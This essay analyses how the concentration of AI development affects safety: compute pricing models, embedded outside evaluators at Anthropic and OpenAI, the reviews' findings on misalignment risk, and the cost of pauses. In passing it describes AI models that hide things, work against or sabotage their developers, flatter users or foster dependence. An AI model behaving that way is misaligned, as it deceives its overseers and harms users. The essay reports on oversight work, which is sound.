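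Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a lab doubles its compute for both purposes. This multiplies s by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster fall from 9 to about 7.6, and the risk of disaster rises from 10% to 11.7%. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to 10.7 and the risk falls to 8.5%.

Higher compute prices have the opposite effect, because labs buy less compute for both safety and performance. When labs are identical, a higher price makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise, the harm from cutting safety spending outweighs the benefit of slower progress. Jensen and colleagues note that far less research exists on how compute improves safety than on how it improves performance, so it is unclear which case applies. θ may also differ between risks. Filtering a chatbot's replies about suicide might get no harder as the model improves, while checking whether a very capable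 model is hiding something would probably get harder.

Giving one lab a large enough discount on compute can make development much safer, because the other labs can't compete and the favoured lab can spend freely on safety. A small discount can increase the risk, because the lab uses its cheaper compute to race harder. Leading labs often get better terms than newcomers, but it is hard to tell whether their advantage is large enough to help.

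Supporting the most responsible lab can backfire in the same way. In the model, subsidizing a lab that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually reduces overall risk, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more worried often increases it. A government or investor who backs a lab for its safety record would need to know how much more worried it is than its rivals.

This model fixes the number of labs, so it leaves out what happens when high prices drive some of them from the frontier. If the remaining labs have more room to be careful, rising costs could reduce risk even when θ is low, but they might not help at all if two evenly matched labs remain.

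### Who checks the largest labs?

Until recently, outside experts mostly tested models shortly before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, OpenAI reported that it had given government institutes and independent evaluators both early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was about to launch.

Apollo Research studies whether models work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses some of the worst risks, because a lab may use the model internally long before releasing it. The danger also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

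In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR has six people there and can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information.

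OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

The terms at OpenAI are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce doesn't consider its access employee-like. OpenAI can refuse requests for further access, though Transluce can publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. An OpenAI board committee will receive the full findings.

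In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the project but judged that it fell short of Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment. He also thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work than an independent assessment.

Critics object to the arrangement at Anthropic too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors can order a bank to change, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

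The teams are small. For its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person. Money is unlikely to be the reason they are small. At the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues estimated as median pay, six evaluators would cost about $2 million a year, and Anthropic was spending that much on compute and infrastructure every half hour in the third quarter of 2026. METR and Transluce don't accept payment for this work, which protects their independence but means someone else has to fund them.

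These arrangements support the claim that scrutiny is concentrated on the largest labs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, supports it too. It is harder to establish that these labs also do more safety work. Anthropic treats information about its compute as commercially sensitive. Even if it published how much compute it uses for safety, the figure would depend on what it counted as safety work, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

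An index that compares labs using their own answers has a similar problem, because a large company has more staff to write policies and fill in surveys. A fair comparison with smaller labs and Chinese labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai would check what each lab does in practice. It would also account for how capable each lab's models are, since a weaker model may need fewer precautions.

### What outside scrutiny has found

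Gathering material for METR, an outside organization, has already helped Anthropic find a break-in it had missed. The company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. It discovered the fourth after coming across more transcripts during its work for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, but found nothing else as serious. Few small companies could afford a search of that size.

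In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A large budget evidently didn't prevent that mistake.

Three METR researchers then reviewed the company's argument about misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of its safeguards or training. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, so the same safeguards might not be enough a year later.

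Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms than the METR team now at Anthropic. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication. Anthropic didn't remove anything, and the researchers kept all their conclusions.

In November, METR, which had more access, reached a similar view of the danger from AI that automates research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

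METR could publish these conclusions but not most of the evidence behind its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Anthropic removed over half of what METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore makes the findings of outside evaluators harder to check. A lab without close rivals would have less reason to keep such evidence secret, though it might also feel less pressure to let evaluators in.

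### Can a large lab afford to pause?

Pausing is a much bigger commitment than hosting six evaluators, but financial pressure doesn't rule out every pause. OpenAI paused some of its training in autumn 2026, while it was missing revenue targets and had put off its stock market listing.

A short pause in research may not cost much. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or roughly $1 billion a week. If half of that was for research, stopping all research for two weeks would leave about $1 billion of computing unused, equal to 2% of the company's annualized revenue. OpenAI could recover some of this by using the chips to serve customers. A lab that is short of chips might earn more during the pause, then lose revenue later because its next model is delayed.

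A long pause is much more expensive. At the same rate, a six-month pause would leave $13 billion of research computing unused while competitors kept improving. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so a lab that stopped alone for six months could end up with its best model competing against free ones. Followers that learn from the leaders' models might slow down too, but probably not enough to protect the lab's sales.

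Even if concentration left a single lab at the frontier, its followers would be only a few months behind, so it couldn't stop for a year without risking its lead. It could pause for longer if the followers agreed to pause too or a government required them to. An agreement is easier to reach and check among three labs than among thirty, which is a better safety argument for concentration than the hope that a leader will slow down by itself.

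Large labs can therefore easily afford evaluators, monitoring and short pauses, but their finances make a long pause by one lab very costly. Anthropic's purchase commitments add to the cost of pausing because it has to pay for most of the chips whether or not it trains on them. OpenAI's decision to judge projects by near-term revenue could also disadvantage safety research that takes years to produce results.

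### Catastrophes and harm to individual users

The number of developers matters more for catastrophes than for harm to individual users. Jensen and colleagues assume in their main case that each lab separately risks causing a disaster. If each of five labs had a 1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be 4.9%, even if none of them was racing. The figure would be lower if the labs copied each other's methods and so shared the same flaws.

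Harm to individual users adds up differently. Suppose 1.2 billion people use chatbots, and each chatbot has a 10% chance of a flaw that seriously harms one user in 100,000. If everyone uses the same chatbot, there is a 10% chance that 12,000 people are harmed. If 60 chatbots with separate flaws share the users equally, about six will be flawed, and together they will harm about 1,200 people. The average is 1,200 either way, but concentration makes the harm less frequent and larger. It also lets one company fix the flaw for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update.

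The new evaluators work mostly on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise treats catastrophic harm from misaligned models as more likely to come from the company's own use than from customers' use. Someone looking for signs that a model is sabotaging a lab's research won't necessarily notice that it makes lonely people more dependent. Transluce may come closer to examining that kind of harm, because it will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect manipulation.

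In early 2026, Meta took part in METR's assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. But the assessment did not cover the AI characters that Meta trains for engagement on Instagram and WhatsApp.
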